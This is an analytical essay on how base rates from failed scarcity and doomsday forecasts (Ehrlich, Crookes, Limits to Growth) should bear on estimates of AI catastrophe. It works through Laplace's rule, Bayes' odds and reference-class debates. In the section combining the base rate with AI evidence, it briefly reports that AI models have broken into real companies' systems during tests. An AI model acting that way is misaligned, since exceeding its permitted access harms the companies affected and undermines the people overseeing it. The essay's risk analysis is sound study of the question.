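If failed forecasts share a mistake, they are weaker evidence that such warnings are usually wrong, so the estimated chance that one is right goes up. Critics who say that scarcity forecasts all made the same mistake therefore can't also count each one as a separate failure. They have a better argument if forecasts of AI catastrophe repeat the mistake, because a good explanation of why it was a mistake is stronger evidence against those forecasts than any count of past failures.

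### Averted cases and the risk of doing nothing

Suppose a historian showed that one of the five catastrophes would have happened if people had ignored the warning. The base rate of catastrophe would stay at 1/7, because the event still didn't occur. But the estimated chance of catastrophe *if nobody responds* would rise to 2/7, or about 29 per cent, because the averted catastrophe would now count too.

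None of the five warnings is likely to have averted the predicted disaster. The chance that it did is under 5 per cent for Crookes's wheat shortage, under 2 per cent each for the Paddocks and Ehrlich, and close to zero for Turner and Deffeyes. These chances add up to at most about 0.09 averted cases, which would raise the second figure only from 14.3 to 15.6 per cent. The two figures are therefore nearly the same for these five forecasts.

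The base rate and the risk without a response would differ if we added a danger that people did avert. If we counted the thinning of the ozone layer as a sixth case and accepted that it would have become a catastrophe, the base rate would fall to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, while the risk without a response would rise to 2/8, or 25 per cent. Someone who looked only at the base rate would treat the successful response as a reason to worry less.

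The risk without a response matters more for deciding whether to act. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explains this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance that one would wipe us out would be about zero. We would still need to deflect them, because the chance is that low only if we do. A government also needs to know how much acting would reduce the risk. If the risk is 25 per cent without a response and 24 per cent with one, an expensive response may not be worthwhile.

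The same reader doubts that anyone can define "no response" for AI, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. That is a real difficulty, but a government can avoid it by comparing the risk under a proposed law with the risk if companies carry on as they are.

Published estimates often leave unclear whether they account for people's response to the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before so many people died. Their estimates already assume a response, so a government that used them to justify doing nothing would remove part of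 the reason they are low.

### Unresolved cases

*The Limits to Growth* has not failed yet, but its first 54 years are still evidence. Its computer runs cover the 128 years from 1972 to 2100, and 42 per cent of that period has passed, so one could count it as 42 per cent of a failed forecast.

That gives it too much weight, because the model puts most of the damage in the later part of the period. What matters is how likely it is that we would have seen the collapse by now if the forecast is right. Call this chance w. Each possible rate p then gets a weight of (1 − p)^5 × (1 − w × p), and the average rate is

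(4 − w) / (28 − 4w)

With w at 0.42, this gives 13.6 per cent. With w at 0.2, which seems more reasonable for a late collapse, it gives 14.0 per cent, close to the 14.3 per cent we get without the book. If the collapse has happened by 2072, the estimate will rise to 2/8, or 25 per cent, and if it clearly hasn't, the estimate will fall to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

Another approach is to count years instead of forecasts, but then the result depends on the length of each trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If we treat the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If we treat it as ten yearly trials, the chance is 52 per cent. They derive a formula that avoids the problem. After T years without an event, the chance that it happens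 in the next t years is

t / (T + t)

For a collapse of the world economy between now and 2072, t is 46. If we start counting in 1972, T is 54 and the formula gives a 46 per cent chance. Starting in 1800 raises T to 226 and lowers the chance to 17 per cent. Neither result is very reliable. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula performs badly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

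Leaving out unresolved forecasts also skews the sample towards short deadlines. Of the five forecasters in the count, only Crookes allowed more than 20 years, whereas Meadows and colleagues, who are left out, allowed a hundred. A forecaster who names an early date can miss it even if the danger is real. The record is therefore better evidence against predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2030 than against predictions of one this century.

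### Combining the base rate with evidence about AI

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a base rate in the light of other evidence, using odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1/7 corresponds to odds of 1 to 6. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming, divided by how probable it is if one isn't.

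AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. Suppose we judge that such incidents had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of catastrophe rise from 1:6 to 2:6, a probability of 25 per cent. The next table shows the results for other starting points and strengths of evidence.

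| Base rate | Ratio 1/3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% (started from 1%) | 0.3% | 0.95% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| 8% (Jeffreys, five cases) | 2.9% | 8% | 21% | 48% |
| 14% (Laplace, five cases) | 5% | 14% | 33% | 63% |
| 25% (Laplace, two cases) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 77% |

These are chances of a catastrophe on the scale the old forecasters described, so the chance of extinction must be lower.

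Choosing the likelihood ratio is the hard part. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that no model connects laboratory findings about misbehaving AI to a chance of extinction, whereas Covid epidemiologists could feed hospital data into models and check the results against actual deaths. It can even be unclear whether an incident should raise or lower the estimate. Break-ins suggest that companies can't fully control their models, but they also alarm people while the damage is still small. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Liam Robins, cites recent incidents as evidence of both. He raised to 30 per cent his estimate of the chance that people could stop a dangerous AI in time, partly because companies and governments reacted to those incidents.

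In an earlier essay, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) first estimated a 30.6 per cent chance of doom by 2040 from arguments about AI itself. He then applied a likelihood ratio of 0.75 for the record of failed doomsday forecasts, in which he included Malthusian ones. Two further ratios, for the views of expert forecasters and of AI developers and officials, brought his estimate down to 2.76 per cent. But he multiplied the probability by these ratios when he should have multiplied the odds. With that corrected, the three ratios together give 3.8 per cent, and the ratio for failed forecasts alone lowers the initial estimate only to about 25 per cent.

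In the 2026 essay he dropped the 0.75 for two reasons. One is that past extinctions would have left nobody to record them, which is true but doesn't excuse failed forecasts of famine. The other is that AI belongs in a different class, made up of cases where leading experts warned that their own field's innovations might cause human extinction. The only other case he could find was nuclear weapons. With one case and no extinction, Laplace's rule gives 1/3 and the Jeffreys prior gives 1/4, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior when the class is this small.

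### Does any reference class fit?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further and argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. They place predictions on a scale. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss, and an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20 per cent with a different set of past accidents. Wars and revolutions are harder to predict, and extinction by AI is even further from any precedent. They accept that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind", but they think we can learn nothing from past inventions, accidents and extinct animals about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

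Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasters are guessing, because they have neither a theory that allows this kind of extrapolation nor a good reference class. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, even after months of discussion. We can't use track records to tell whose estimate is best. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose a forecaster who is perfect except for never going below 1 per cent. The famine record doesn't help either, since five failed forecasts are only 1.05 times as likely if one in a million such forecasts comes true as they are if 1 per cent do.

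They aim this argument at people who cite high probabilities of catastrophe to justify restricting AI, but it applies equally to people who cite Ehrlich to justify a low probability. If no reference class fits AI, his failed forecasts aren't evidence that AI is safe.

Freitas-Groff's reply is to use many imperfect reference classes and see how far they disagree. His included dangers such as asteroids, faulty products and the fate of other species after humans arrived. Depending on how he combined them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He considers this useful because it shows that a high estimate depends on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. But the top of his range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the numbers are unreliable.

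A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against restricting AI development and favour policies that help even if the danger is negligible. One of their readers asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the danger is great. Leaving AI unrestricted is sensible only if the risk is below some level, even if no one states it.

A government can work out that level without knowing the risk. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If the rule costs $100 billion, it is worth having whenever the risk without it exceeds 0.2 per cent, since half of 0.2 per cent of $100 trillion is $100 billion. Every base rate in the table above is higher than that, so the rule is worth having whichever one we use. If the rule costs $5 trillion, the threshold is 10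 per cent, and the decision depends on whether we use Laplace's rule or the Jeffreys prior. We can't settle that choice with five old forecasts.
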